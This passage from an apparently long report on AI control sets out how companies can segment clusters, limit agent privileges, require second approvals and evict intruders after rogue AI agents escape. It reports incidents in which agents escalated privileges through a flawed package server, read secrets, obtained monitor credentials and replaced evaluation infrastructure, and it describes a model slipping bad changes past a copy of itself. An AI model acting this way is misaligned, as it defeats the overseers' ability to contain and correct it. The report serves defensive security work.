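Renting replacements may not be possible either. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers who had capacity were keeping it despite higher prices.

Still, $6 million is small compared with the harm that a full stop might prevent. If a full stop has a 1% chance of preventing more than $600 million of damage, it is worth more than $6 million on average. But staff may have to act on weak evidence many times. If only one alarm in 20 is real and they stop everything each time, they spend $120 million for each rogue deployment they interrupt, before counting any other costs. Stopping a separate segment of 2,000 GPUs for a day costs $120,000 at the same price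 per GPU, one-fiftieth as much as a full stop.

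## How do segmentation and least privilege limit what must be retaken?

Stopping 2,000 GPUs instead of 100,000 is enough only if the intruder can't get from those 2,000 to the rest. Segmentation means dividing a cluster so that control of one part does not give access to the others. Least privilege means giving each person, program and agent only the permissions its task needs. Companies mostly adopt both to limit how far intruders can get, but these measures also determine how much the staff must retake afterwards.

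### Counting what an intruder can reach

To work this out, staff can draw the cluster as a graph in which every machine, account and service is a point. A link runs from A to B if whoever controls A can use it to take control of B, for instance because A stores an administrator password for B. There may be no link back from B to A. An administrator's account controls the machines it can log in to, but an intruder on one of those machines can take over the account only if the administrator types a password there while the intruder is watching.

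Staff have to retake whatever the intruder first compromised and everything it could reach from there. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 machines and one administrator password works on all of them. An intruder that takes over one machine and finds the password can reach all 1,000. If the company divides the cluster into ten segments of 100 machines, each with its own password and no links to the others, the intruder can reach only the 100 in its segment.

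Now suppose all 1,000 machines install their software from one server. Whoever controls this server can put software on any machine, so links run from it to all ten segments. As long as the machines can only request packages, no link runs back to the server, and the intruder is still confined to 100 machines. But if the server has a flaw that lets a user take it over, the intruder can use it to reach all 1,000 machines.

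| Design | What staff must retake after one machine falls |
|---|---|
| Flat cluster | 1,000 machines |
| Ten segments with no links between them | 100 machines |
| Ten segments and a shared package server without a usable flaw | 100 machines |
| Ten segments and a shared package server with a usable flaw | 1,000 machines and the server |
| Ten segments, each with its own package server | 100 machines and one server |

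If *p* is the chance that the server has a usable flaw, the average number of systems to retake is 100 + 901*p*, or about 190 if *p* is 10%. But in an actual incident the number is either 100 or 1,001, and staff may not know which until they have examined the server. OpenAI's Artifactory was in this position in July.

Giving each of ten segments its own package server helps even if all ten servers have the same flaw, because an intruder in one segment can't send requests to the other nine servers. The company has to patch ten servers instead of one and give each a different administrator password. The servers also need to get new packages from a source that no segment can alter.

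A graph like this can overstate the damage, because an intruder may not have used every link open to it. If staff have trustworthy records showing that nothing crossed into a segment, they can leave that segment running. The graph can also understate the damage, because it leaves out links created by flaws that staff don't know about.

A list of permissions can also hide indirect access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another account's access to it. An agent could also influence other agents that have more access than it does. A reviewer who checks each permission separately might find them all harmless, so staff need to calculate what each agent can reach through its combined permissions.

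### Where to put the boundaries

The table applies this to the main parts of an AI company's infrastructure. The last column lists credentials that would create the most dangerous links.

| Part | Why it needs a boundary | What it should never hold |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' execution machines | They run code that nobody has reviewed | Administrator credentials for any other part |
| Inference servers | They hold the weights and answer requests from many services | Credentials for outside services or for releasing code |
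| Training clusters | They hold the weights and most of the GPUs | Administrator credentials for inference servers or other training clusters |
| Code deployment | It can change the software on many machines | Administrator credentials for monitoring or recovery systems |
| Identity service and secrets store | They can give access to almost everything | Passwords for out-of-band controllers, backups or emergency accounts |
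| Monitoring | Staff depend on it when they distrust everything else | Permission to change the machines it watches |
| Out-of-band management | It can switch off or reinstall machines | Passwords that also work in the cluster or in several segments |

Some of these boundaries interfere little with normal work. Redwood Research points out that inference servers don't need to open outgoing connections, so a company can block all such connections. Agents that need a model for their experiments can usually query the shared inference service, so the weights stay on servers that the agents don't control.

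Code deployment is harder to separate. The agents can reach the inference and scaffold servers through their own code changes, and blocking those changes would give up much of the agents' usefulness, so the company can only check the changes.

Monitoring and recovery systems need their own administrators because staff need these systems most after a cluster administrator's account is compromised. If that account can also switch off alerts and delete backups, the intruder can stop staff from noticing the intrusion and repairing the damage. The separation has to include the administrators' laptops and login accounts.

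Monitoring systems should receive records from the cluster but be unable to send it commands. Recovery systems must be able to send commands to the cluster and should accept none from anything in it.

Many monitoring products use sensors that run with administrator rights on every machine and accept updates from a central server. That server is another shared service that can reconnect all the segments. A company can limit this risk by using sensors that only send data, or by running a separate update server for each segment.

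### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential stops working after a set time unless the identity service renews it. If all credentials in a segment last an hour and staff block renewals at 14:00, every stolen copy is useless by 15:00, including those that staff don't know about. By contrast, OpenAI reports that on 9 July its agents obtained Artifactory access tokens that were valid for a year.

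Credential expiry helps more with recapture than with prevention. At the rough rate used earlier, 100 agents could take 36,000 actions before a one-hour credential expired. An intruder that still controls a machine can renew that machine's credentials in the normal way, so staff have to block renewals. Expiry doesn't help if the intruder has the key that signs new credentials.

Blocking renewals also stops legitimate work. If the identity service fails for more than an hour, every job that depends on it may stop, even if nobody has broken in.

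### A separate identity for each agent

Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one Artifactory password by design. When agents share an account, staff can't tell from the account name which agent did something, and they can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others. If each agent has its own identity, staff can revoke that identity and search the records for everything done under it. Separate identities also make prevention easier, because the company can give each agent different permissions.

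*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends going further by tying permissions to an agent's current task instead of a lasting identity. The agent would need new authorisation for anything outside that task. A company can still use the identity to record which agent acted, and use the task to decide what the agent may do.

Companies have rarely limited employees' permissions to what each task requires, because nobody can set up those permissions again for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can work out the necessary permissions for agents because their tasks arrive as text. It concludes that the approach is feasible but not ready for deployment. It also argues that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential the company never issued.

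In the July incident, OpenAI hadn't given its agents administrator credentials for Artifactory, but a flaw in the service let them turn an ordinary credential into an administrator one. Withholding a credential protects against its misuse only if the agent can't reach anything that could create or reveal it.

Working out permissions from the task is also difficult. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that tasks can be ambiguous and that a manipulated instruction may ask for more than the task needs. It distinguishes several things a company has to limit:

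- which tools an agent can see, and whether the current step needs the chosen tool
- which file, recipient or amount the agent can apply the tool to
- how much data the tool returns
- what the agent can pass on to other agents

Agents can't be relied on to limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time. The study measured agents' choices among tools they already had, so it doesn't show that they would break into anything. But the result is a good reason to have a separate system enforce the limits.

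### Limits on outgoing traffic

A company can limit where a machine sends data and how much it sends. Limits on destinations have to cover indirect routes, such as the one OpenAI's agents found through Artifactory.

Limits on volume rely on the weights being large. The table assumes a one-terabyte model, agents that each write 100 tokens a second, and four bytes per token.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send out the weights | Agents whose full output fits within the limit |
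|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 310,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | About 3,100 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 310 |

A tighter limit on outbound data gives staff longer to notice a theft but allows fewer agents to run. The company can fit more agents under the same limit by keeping their reasoning inside the boundary and sending out only the results. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the text, this allows ten times as many agents.

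Limiting outbound traffic gives staff more time to retake the cluster. If they find a rogue deployment after two days behind a limit of 10 megabits per second, it can't have sent more than about a fifth of the weights through that boundary, so retaking the cluster is still worthwhile. But the limit doesn't stop the deployment from working inside the boundary, and two days is enough time to send out passwords or research code.

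### What the standards recommend

*Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside their network. A company should not trust a machine just because it is on the company network. It should decide each access request separately and grant only the privileges needed for the task, for one session at a time.

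NIST compares an ordinary network to an airport, where anyone past the security checkpoint can walk around the departure area. It says these areas of automatic trust should be as small as possible. For a company retaking its cluster, that means fewer machines behind each checkpoint.

The weak point is the software that grants access. NIST warns that an attacker who takes it over could approve connections that the company would otherwise refuse. In the graph, this software is another shared service with links to every segment. NIST recommends logging and auditing changes to its configuration, and keeping copies in several places in case of an outage. But if all the copies take their rules from one source, compromising that source would compromise every copy, so a company that wants to limit what it must retake would need separate rules and administrators for its most important segments.

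*Zero Trust Architecture* sets out principles that NIST expects most organisations to mix with older methods. For a later, voluntary practice guide, NIST and 24 outside collaborators built 19 examples from commercial products.

RAND, a US research organisation, published a report in 2024 on how AI companies can protect model weights. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers a company could withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods, used by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs and SL3 as protection against organised cybercriminals or insiders. A company at SL5 could withstand a state that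 has made it a priority target.

A non-profit task force has since turned the top level into a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold every system that needs direct access to the weights, including training and inference systems. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Agents run their experiments outside the enclaves, on machines with few privileges.

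This design would make a complete rogue instance much harder to start, because an agent's execution machine would have no weights and the machines with weights would not run unsigned code. It wouldn't necessarily stop an unauthorised client from querying the inference service. The draft also prohibits interactive coding in the enclaves, which conflicts with research in which agents need to work on the weights interactively.

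The draft also calls for AI chips that prevent their own host computer from reading the weights, which the host can do in most clusters. But Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the host's main processor to isolate their memory.

No company is yet known to meet this standard, which exists only as a preliminary version from March 2026. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft counts misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat but contains no measures specifically against them. RAND's levels measure how well a company resists attackers, not how quickly it could retake a cluster. A company could protect its weights from theft very well and still have a single control plane whose loss would force it to stop every machine.

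RAND has also adapted its security levels to research know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which notes that know-how can't be isolated like a file of weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A company can segment its code repositories, but retaking one doesn't remove what an intruder has already learned from it.

### What companies have done

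In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a set of stronger safeguards for its more capable models. The measures it announced included preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the environments that hold the model weights, two-person approval for access to the weights, and restrictions on what software employees' computers could run. Anthropic designed these protections mainly to prevent theft and misuse, and they don't show how many systems it would have to retake after losing one.

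OpenAI's changes after the July incident are more relevant to retaking a cluster. The table sorts them by the status OpenAI gave for each in August 2026.

| Status | Changes |
|---|---|
| Completed during the July response | Requiring every job in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine; deleting that environment's private links to the web cache; blocking new public entry points; removing Artifactory |
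| Described as in force | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk jobs, except through a service that provides cached pages; independent network controls on the sandbox and on the cluster |
| Under way | Limiting outgoing traffic from all research clusters to approved destinations; isolating, restricting or replacing shared services; installing more sensors on hosts |
| In development | Tools that use OpenAI's own models to test the boundaries regularly; a company-wide tool to stop evaluations by type of job, agent or task |

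OpenAI's technical report lists everything in the last three rows under the heading "Changes made", although much of it was unfinished. The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August also differ slightly. The technical report states that high-risk code has to run in isolated virtual machines, while the shorter summary says the company is still "implementing more isolated sandboxes". According to the summary, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls and other work needed further upgrades. The METR and Redwood investigation does not independently check these changes.

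The new design is meant to leave an intruder few or no ways out of a cluster, even if it takes over the whole cluster. That is the right aim for recapture, because staff could then isolate one cluster without suspecting all the others. Replacing shared services matters most, because a shared service caused the earlier design to fail. But the published plan doesn't mention separate administrators for monitoring, even though the agents had obtained credentials for the monitoring sensors.

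### What it costs

The delay at OpenAI is the nearest thing to a measurement of how much segmentation and least privilege slow research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other research jobs were waiting until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI doesn't put a figure on the cost. The pause also made time for other safety work, and adding boundaries to a running cluster probably takes more work than building them in from the start.

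Segmentation can leave hardware idle because one segment can't use another's spare machines. Suppose ten teams share 20,000 GPUs, and each team needs either 1,000 or 3,000 on a given day, with equal probability. If each team has a fixed segment of 2,000, it uses 1,000 on quiet days and 2,000 on busy ones, so an average of 75% of the GPUs are in use. If the teams share one pool, busy teams can use the GPUs that quiet teams don't need, and the average rises to about 94%.

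Fixed segments lose the use of about 3,770 GPUs, which costs $226,000 a day at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Stopping one segment for a day instead of the whole cluster saves $1.08 million, so fixed segments would pay for themselves through cheaper stops only if the company had to stop a cluster about every five days. The better reason for segmentation is that it limits the harm an intruder can do. A company can recover much of the lost use by moving idle machines between segments, as long as it wipes and reinstalls them each time so that an intruder can't move with them.

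Training across several sites would suffer most under the SL5 draft, because large transfers between weight enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible, and speculate that sites could exchange updates by disk once a day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies can't reach SL5 alone, and that they have too little reason to try, because each additional layer costs much more while many of the benefits go to the rest of society.

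Tight permissions also block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that researchers measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed way to do this. If 100 agents together take 36,000 actions an hour and the system wrongly refuses 1% of them, staff would have 360 refusals to review every hour. At one minute each, that would keep six people fully occupied.

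Staff in that position will be tempted to grant permanent exceptions. Each exception may be reasonable, but if each gives two segments full access to one another, nine can be enough to rejoin a cluster of ten segments. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine into a security gap. Exceptions should therefore expire automatically, and staff should recalculate what each segment can reach whenever they grant one. They also need to keep old versions of the graph, because an intruder may have used a link that has since been removed.

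## Can a second approval stop an AI agent without delaying the rescue?

Under multi-party authorization, a sensitive action takes effect only after a second, independent party approves it. This is useful where segmentation can't help much, such as when agents change the code of the inference and scaffold servers. But responders also need to change those servers during an incident, and waiting for approval gives the intruder more time to act.

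### One change to a monitor

Google uses a system of this kind, Binary Authorization for Borg, for its own software (Google, 2019; Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Borg schedules jobs on Google's machines, much as Kubernetes does elsewhere. Google built the check to guard against employees who misuse their access and outsiders who steal an employee's credentials. An AI agent with a developer's permissions poses much the same problem.

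Suppose an agent proposes a change to the program that monitors other agents. The change makes the monitor faster, but it also makes the monitor skip some actions. Under the process in Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, four things have to happen before the new version runs:

1. The agent submits the change to the central code repository. It has no permission to edit the running monitor.
2. At least one engineer other than the author reviews the change, and the owners of the monitor have to approve it.
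3. A locked-down build system, which the author can't alter, turns the approved code into a program. It also signs a certificate that lists the source code, the build settings and a hash of the finished program.
4. The control plane checks the certificate and refuses to start the program if anything is wrong.

*Deploying Code* (Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues), a chapter of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), describes three separate checks in the last step. The control plane verifies that the signature is genuine, that the hash matches the program, and that the program meets the rules for this service. One rule might be that the source code came from the reviewed repository.

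Borg makes these checks even if whoever submits the job has permission to start it, so an agent with an engineer's stolen password still can't run an unreviewed monitor. Kubernetes has no such check by default. The financial technology company Block notes that Kubernetes will run a program regardless of who built or signed it, and has added its own signature check.

Reviewers also have to look at settings, because one setting can disable a monitor without any change to its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests. It mistakenly affected traffic from about 50,000 people between May 2025 and April 2026. A second reviewer might have approved the mistake too. But Spradlin and colleagues write that even companies that keep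 their settings in a code repository rarely review them as strictly as code. Google's default rules require the same review for both.

Anyone who steals the signing key can sign anything, so the build commands that developers write must not have access to it. The nodes must also accept jobs only from the control plane, or an intruder could bypass the signature check. An intruder with administrator control of the control plane or the host may be able to switch the check off. OpenAI's agents replaced parts of the evaluation infrastructure on 19 July only after they had taken over a node, and by then a signature check might no longer have stopped them.

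Google also re-checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies their owners of any that break the rules. This helps find forgotten exceptions, but an altered monitor could run for up to a day before the check flags it.

### Which actions need a second party

People can't review every action an agent takes. If 100 agents take a total of 36,000 actions an hour and each review lasts ten minutes, one reviewer can keep up only if no more than one action in 6,000 needs approval. The company therefore has to limit approval to a few kinds of action whose consequences are hard to undo.

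| Action | Why it needs approval | What the approver should see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or copying model weights | It could lead to a complete rogue instance or a theft | Which account wants them, on which machine and for how long |
| Changing permissions | An agent could widen its own access or another account's | Everything the account could reach afterwards |
| Changing logs or monitors | Staff might not see what happens next | The exact change, and which activity would no longer be covered |
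| Starting a large job | It could supply compute for many unauthorised agents | The program, and how much compute its owner is already using |

The approver of a large job needs to know the owner's total use, because ten jobs each just below the threshold could add up to a very large one. Even so, Shlegeris's ten GPUs for an hour would be below any practical threshold. Requiring approval for large jobs can keep a rogue deployment small but probably can't stop it from starting.

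Approvals work better for narrow requests. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in the same Google book, points out that an approver can be much more confident about a specific command than about broad access. An approver can judge a request like "let this job read this checkpoint for one hour", but granting "give this agent administrator access" in effect approves whatever the agent does next.

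Research code is a harder case. Google says that iterative machine-learning development is poorly suited to human review before each run, so it uses other controls, which it doesn't specify. But this is the work that AI companies want research agents to do. A sensible compromise is to let agents run unreviewed experiments in a segment without model weights or administrator credentials, and to require approval when they request anything outside it.

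### What the companies have adopted

Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections describes a two-person rule for model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic also introduced extra reviews of some changes, mandatory signatures and designated owners for critical parts.

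These measures are a reasonable defence against one stolen account, but Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard's scope. It defined them as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic was writing about employees, but a research agent working on an inference server would fit the description.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. The company also has an automated review of infrastructure code before it is merged into the main repository. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, by October 2026 Anthropic was signing all internal token traffic, the text that passes in and out of its models, and the signatures had already caught one harmless error. The company aims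 to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

Google requires its check for services that can access user data and other sensitive information. Google describes the check for production software in general and doesn't specify how the company protects model weights or approves requests from AI agents.

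### When a second reviewer adds little

Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of bad changes, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that both miss a given bad change is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Out of 10,000 bad changes, about 25 would get past both reviewers, compared with about 500 past a single reviewer.

The errors may well be related. Both reviewers might trust the same misleading test result or fail to understand the same part of the code. Let *c* be the chance that a bad change has some feature that makes both reviewers miss it, and suppose that their other errors are unrelated. If each still misses 5% overall, then:

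chance that both miss = *c* + (0.05 − *c*)² / (1 − *c*)

If a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from such shared causes, *c* is 0.01 and the result is 1.16%, more than four times the figure for unrelated errors.

| Share of each reviewer's misses with a shared cause | Chance that both miss | Bad changes approved out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 25 |
| 10% | 0.70% | 70 |
| 20% | 1.16% | 116 |
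| 50% | 2.56% | 256 |
| All | 5% | 500 |

Having one copy of a model review a change written by another is a serious problem, because both copies have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, and the 2025 ASL-3 report mentions using Claude to help review routine changes. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on LessWrong, raises a related worry about models writing the security code meant to contain them.

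The table may even be too optimistic about this case. Its figures assume that bad changes are chosen at random, but a model trying to get a bad change through can choose one that it would itself approve. Two copies of the model might also have the same goal. The reviewer's average error rate on ordinary mistakes is then very weak evidence of its chance of stopping the change.

Adding a weaker reviewer with different flaws can catch more bad changes than adding a second copy of a strong one. If the main reviewer misses 5% of bad changes and a different model misses 15%, the two together miss 0.75%, as long as their errors are unrelated. Two copies of the main reviewer together miss 1.16% if a fifth of each copy's misses come from a shared flaw and the rest are unrelated. A company can estimate this for its own reviewers by planting 1,000 harmless test changes that imitate bad ones. If each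 reviewer misses 50, unrelated errors should leave two or three that both miss. If both miss the same twelve, the company has much less protection than unrelated errors would give it.

People may also approve requests by habit. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic reports that its automated mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, though the company was testing its own product.

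Suppose a tired reviewer reads half of the changes carefully, missing 5% of the bad ones, and approves the other half without reading them. Overall, this person misses 52.5% of bad changes. If an AI reviewer that misses 5% must also approve each change, and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the two together miss about 2.6%. With an attentive person who misses only 5%, they would miss 0.25%. Asking people to approve fewer changes may therefore do more good than adding another approver.

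People can also wrongly overrule a good automated check. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. A change to a monitor should wait if either reviewer objects, and the other reviewer shouldn't be able to dismiss the objection alone.

Two approvals are also not independent if one intruder can give both. Barrett and colleagues warn that the approvers in a large company often all use the same type of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise the rest. For very risky operations, they suggest an additional confirmation on a separately secured phone. This protects against compromised computers but not against a dishonest employee, who would confirm the request, so they recommend combining it with a second person's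 approval.

Finally, the approver has to be able to refuse. An engineer may not want to reject a request from a manager or from someone standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit at least a sample of approvals.

### When the approval system is part of the emergency

During an intrusion, the approval system may be down because the intruder damaged it or because responders switched off the identity service it depends on. The intruder might also control the system, in which case it could approve its own requests and reject the responders' requests.

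Companies therefore keep an emergency route around normal approvals, which security engineers call "breakglass" after the glass on a fire alarm. Google has a flag that lets a developer run software without the usual review or signature. The developer has to give a justification, which the system records with a copy of the code. The system also alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service.

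The flag also works if the approval check fails. But the job still runs on Borg, so the flag would be of little use if an intruder controlled the scheduler. To retake the cluster then, responders would need emergency credentials kept outside it and out-of-band access to its machines.

Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting emergency access to the engineers who keep the systems running. They would allow emergency access to the company network only from "panic rooms" with additional physical security. Staff should monitor every use and test the route regularly. An AI agent could steal a password for emergency access, but it would have more trouble getting into a locked room.

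Emergency access is an attractive target because it bypasses the other checks. Spradlin and colleagues want every use to trigger an alarm and a quick audit, and to be rare enough that a malicious one stands out. But the audit happens only after the access has been used. If someone takes 15 minutes to respond to the alarm, 100 agents each acting once every 10 seconds could take 9,000 actions first.

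If an engineer opens a general command session during an emergency, a log that the session began doesn't show what they did in it, and a knowledgeable insider can evade many tools that record sessions. A company can avoid some of this by preparing narrow emergency commands, such as "disconnect this segment", and keeping general access for problems nobody foresaw. In those cases, a second on-call engineer could approve each command over a separate channel, which keeps some independent review without waiting for the normal release process.

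Responders should still review emergency changes afterwards, including their own. Google points out elsewhere in the book that a quick change is more likely to take effect before an attacker can act but gets less testing, and that going back to an older version can bring back a vulnerability.

A company also has to decide whether to let requests through when the approval service doesn't answer. Spradlin and colleagues note that doing so is often necessary to keep a service available. For an AI cluster this would be risky, because an intruder could get its requests through by making the approval service fail. Refusing all requests is safer against the intruder but could also block the responders.

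### Two to start, one to stop

The company can resolve much of this conflict by requiring two parties only for starting something sensitive or widening access. Those actions wait if the approval service is down. One party can stop something or narrow access without going through the approval service.

If someone wrongly stops a job, the company loses some work but can start the job again, whereas it may not be able to undo what follows from wrongly giving an agent access to the weights.

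A requirement for two approvals also gives an intruder a way to prevent the rescue. Suppose two engineers are on call and both have to agree to a stop. An intruder that has taken over one of their accounts can block the stop by refusing. If either engineer can stop the job alone, the intruder has to block both. Requiring both approvals can also delay a stop when there is no intruder. If each engineer has a 90% chance of responding within ten minutes, independently of the other, there is an 81% chance that both will respond in that time and a 99% chance that at least one will.

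Anthropic's response to its July incidents comes close to this rule, though Anthropic doesn't describe it as a rule. It built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person without waiting for approval. Some high-risk training environments, by contrast, stayed paused until someone could review them manually.

The rule needs to define stopping carefully, because switching off a monitor stops a program but gives more freedom to every agent it was watching. Deleting logs or revoking a responder's account would also help the intruder. These actions should need approval from two parties, whatever the command is called. One party should be able to stop ordinary jobs, remove an agent's permissions or disconnect a network segment, as long as monitoring and recovery systems keep working.

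One objection is that making it easy to stop work on the cluster invites sabotage and false alarms. An angry employee or an outside hacker with one stolen account could interrupt an expensive training run. An agent might end a safety test that was about to expose it. This is plausible, since Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude as routinely having enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier.

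The cost of letting one person stop GPUs alone depends mostly on how many that person can stop. If 500 employees have this power and each uses it wrongly once every five years, the company has 100 mistaken stops a year. If each mistake stops all 100,000 GPUs for an hour, the company loses $25 million a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour. If each stops only a segment of 2,000 for an hour, it loses $500,000. Companies could let many people stop one segment and give only a few the power to stop everything alone. Who should have that authority is partly for executives to decide.

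Agents don't need the same permissions as people. An ordinary agent could have permission to end its own job but not anyone else's, while a designated monitor could end the tasks it watches. Barrett and colleagues also describe a rate limiter, a separate service that issues permission for each machine before an automated change proceeds, and suggest using it for reboots. This would prevent one faulty or hijacked program from restarting the whole cluster. Applying the same limit to on-call engineers would bring back the delay the rule is meant to avoid, so an alarm and a later review make more sense for them.

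These measures reduce the damage from a mistaken stop, but if 19 stops in 20 turn out to be unnecessary, staff will start approving restarts out of habit, as people do with Claude Code's permission requests. Before two staff members can restart a job, they should have to record why it stopped and what they checked.

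## How is a cluster rebuilt so that the intruder cannot return?

Two people and a written reason may be enough to restart one job, but before staff restart a whole cluster after an intrusion, they have to remove every route by which the intruder could act or return. Security engineers call this eviction. Some of the most detailed public instructions for it were written after an attack by human spies.

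In 2020, hackers added malicious code to Orion, a network-monitoring product from the company SolarWinds, and used it to get into several US government agencies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. In May 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told the affected agencies how to get the hackers out. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* says they must complete the steps fully and in order.

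### The order of work

Responders first need a channel where the intruder can't read or fake messages, clean laptops, and a safe place to keep their plans. An AI company's internal wiki and chat are poor choices because agents may have access to them.

Then they find out how far the intruder got. CISA has agencies list every credential that the compromised server stored or used, then every system those credentials opened. Staff must treat any system the hackers may have entered this way as compromised and the credentials on it as stolen, so the list can grow quickly. If staff can't confirm that all the activity was harmless, they must assume the hackers hold the server's most powerful credentials.

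Staff next choose when to begin the eviction. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025) recommends weighing a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker, and considering how much disruption the recovery will cause. CISA gave some agencies 90 days to finish an eviction, and had them investigate before they disconnected from the internet. That order may work against a patient human spy, but agents work at machine speed, so staff should isolate the cluster first. They can then start the eviction once they have clean software, replacement keys and enough rested engineers.

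The table gives CISA's main steps in order, with a rough equivalent of each for an AI cluster.

| CISA's step | Equivalent in an AI cluster |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the network from the internet | Isolate the cluster from the internet and from the company's other clusters |
| Replace the master key of the identity system | Replace every key that signs credentials |
| Remove known malicious programs | End known rogue jobs and delete their accounts and files |
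| Check and reload the software of network devices | Do the same for switches and out-of-band controllers |
| Rebuild compromised machines | Reinstall every node, including the control plane's own |
| Replace all other passwords and keys | Replace everything in the secrets store |
| Verify each step, then reconnect | Test the cluster in isolation, then reconnect it in stages |

CISA expected agencies to be offline for three to five days. At $6 million a day for 100,000 GPUs, that would cost $18–30 million. CISA lets an agency keep unaffected machines online if it can authoritatively identify all the compromised machines and accounts. Identifying them is much easier in a segmented cluster. In separate advice to leaders, CISA suggests hiring an outside company with experience of evicting such attackers. Such a company also has laptops and accounts that the intruder probably hasn't touched.

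CISA also wants machines switched on for as long as possible during the eviction, because a machine that is off does not receive the changes. A node that is away for repair then could come back with the old software and passwords. Staff need a list of such machines, and should let each one connect only to a quarantine network until they have reinstalled its software.

### Why replacing credentials one at a time fails

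Suppose an intruder has two passwords, A and B, and either one opens the secrets store. Staff replace A and save the new version in the store, where the intruder uses B to read it. Staff then replace B and save it there too, and the intruder reads it using the new A. The intruder now has the new versions of both passwords.

The same thing can happen with the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July, as long as one working credential always gives access to the replacements. At five minutes per secret, ten engineers would need about eight hours to replace them all, which is enough time for an agent to read the new secrets as they are added. Staff therefore have to cut off access to the store first, then replace every secret before restoring access.

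They also have to replace some keys twice. Active Directory, the Microsoft identity system that the agencies used, signs its login tickets with a master key. After a change, it still accepts the previous key so that people don't lose their sessions, which means the hackers' copy still works. CISA therefore requires a second change, but only after the first has reached every server.

CISA places most other password resets after the rebuild. If an administrator types a new password into a machine that the intruder still controls, the intruder gets that password too.

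Staff should keep a record of the credentials they cancel, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one afterwards. CISA recommends watching for failed logins after the network-device passwords change. Some will come from forgotten scripts, but a failed login with a stolen key could be the first sign that the intruder is back.

### What survives a new operating system

Reinstalling the operating system rewrites a server's main disk but doesn't normally change firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips. Firmware starts before the operating system and can affect everything that runs afterwards.

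| Layer | Why a reinstallation misses it | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Server firmware | It is in a chip on the main circuit board | Reload the manufacturer's version and check it |
| Out-of-band controller | It is a separate small computer | Reload its software, reset its settings and accounts |
| Drives, network cards and GPUs | Each has firmware of its own | Reload it where possible, otherwise replace the device |
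| Switches and firewalls | They are outside the server | Reload their software and compare their settings |

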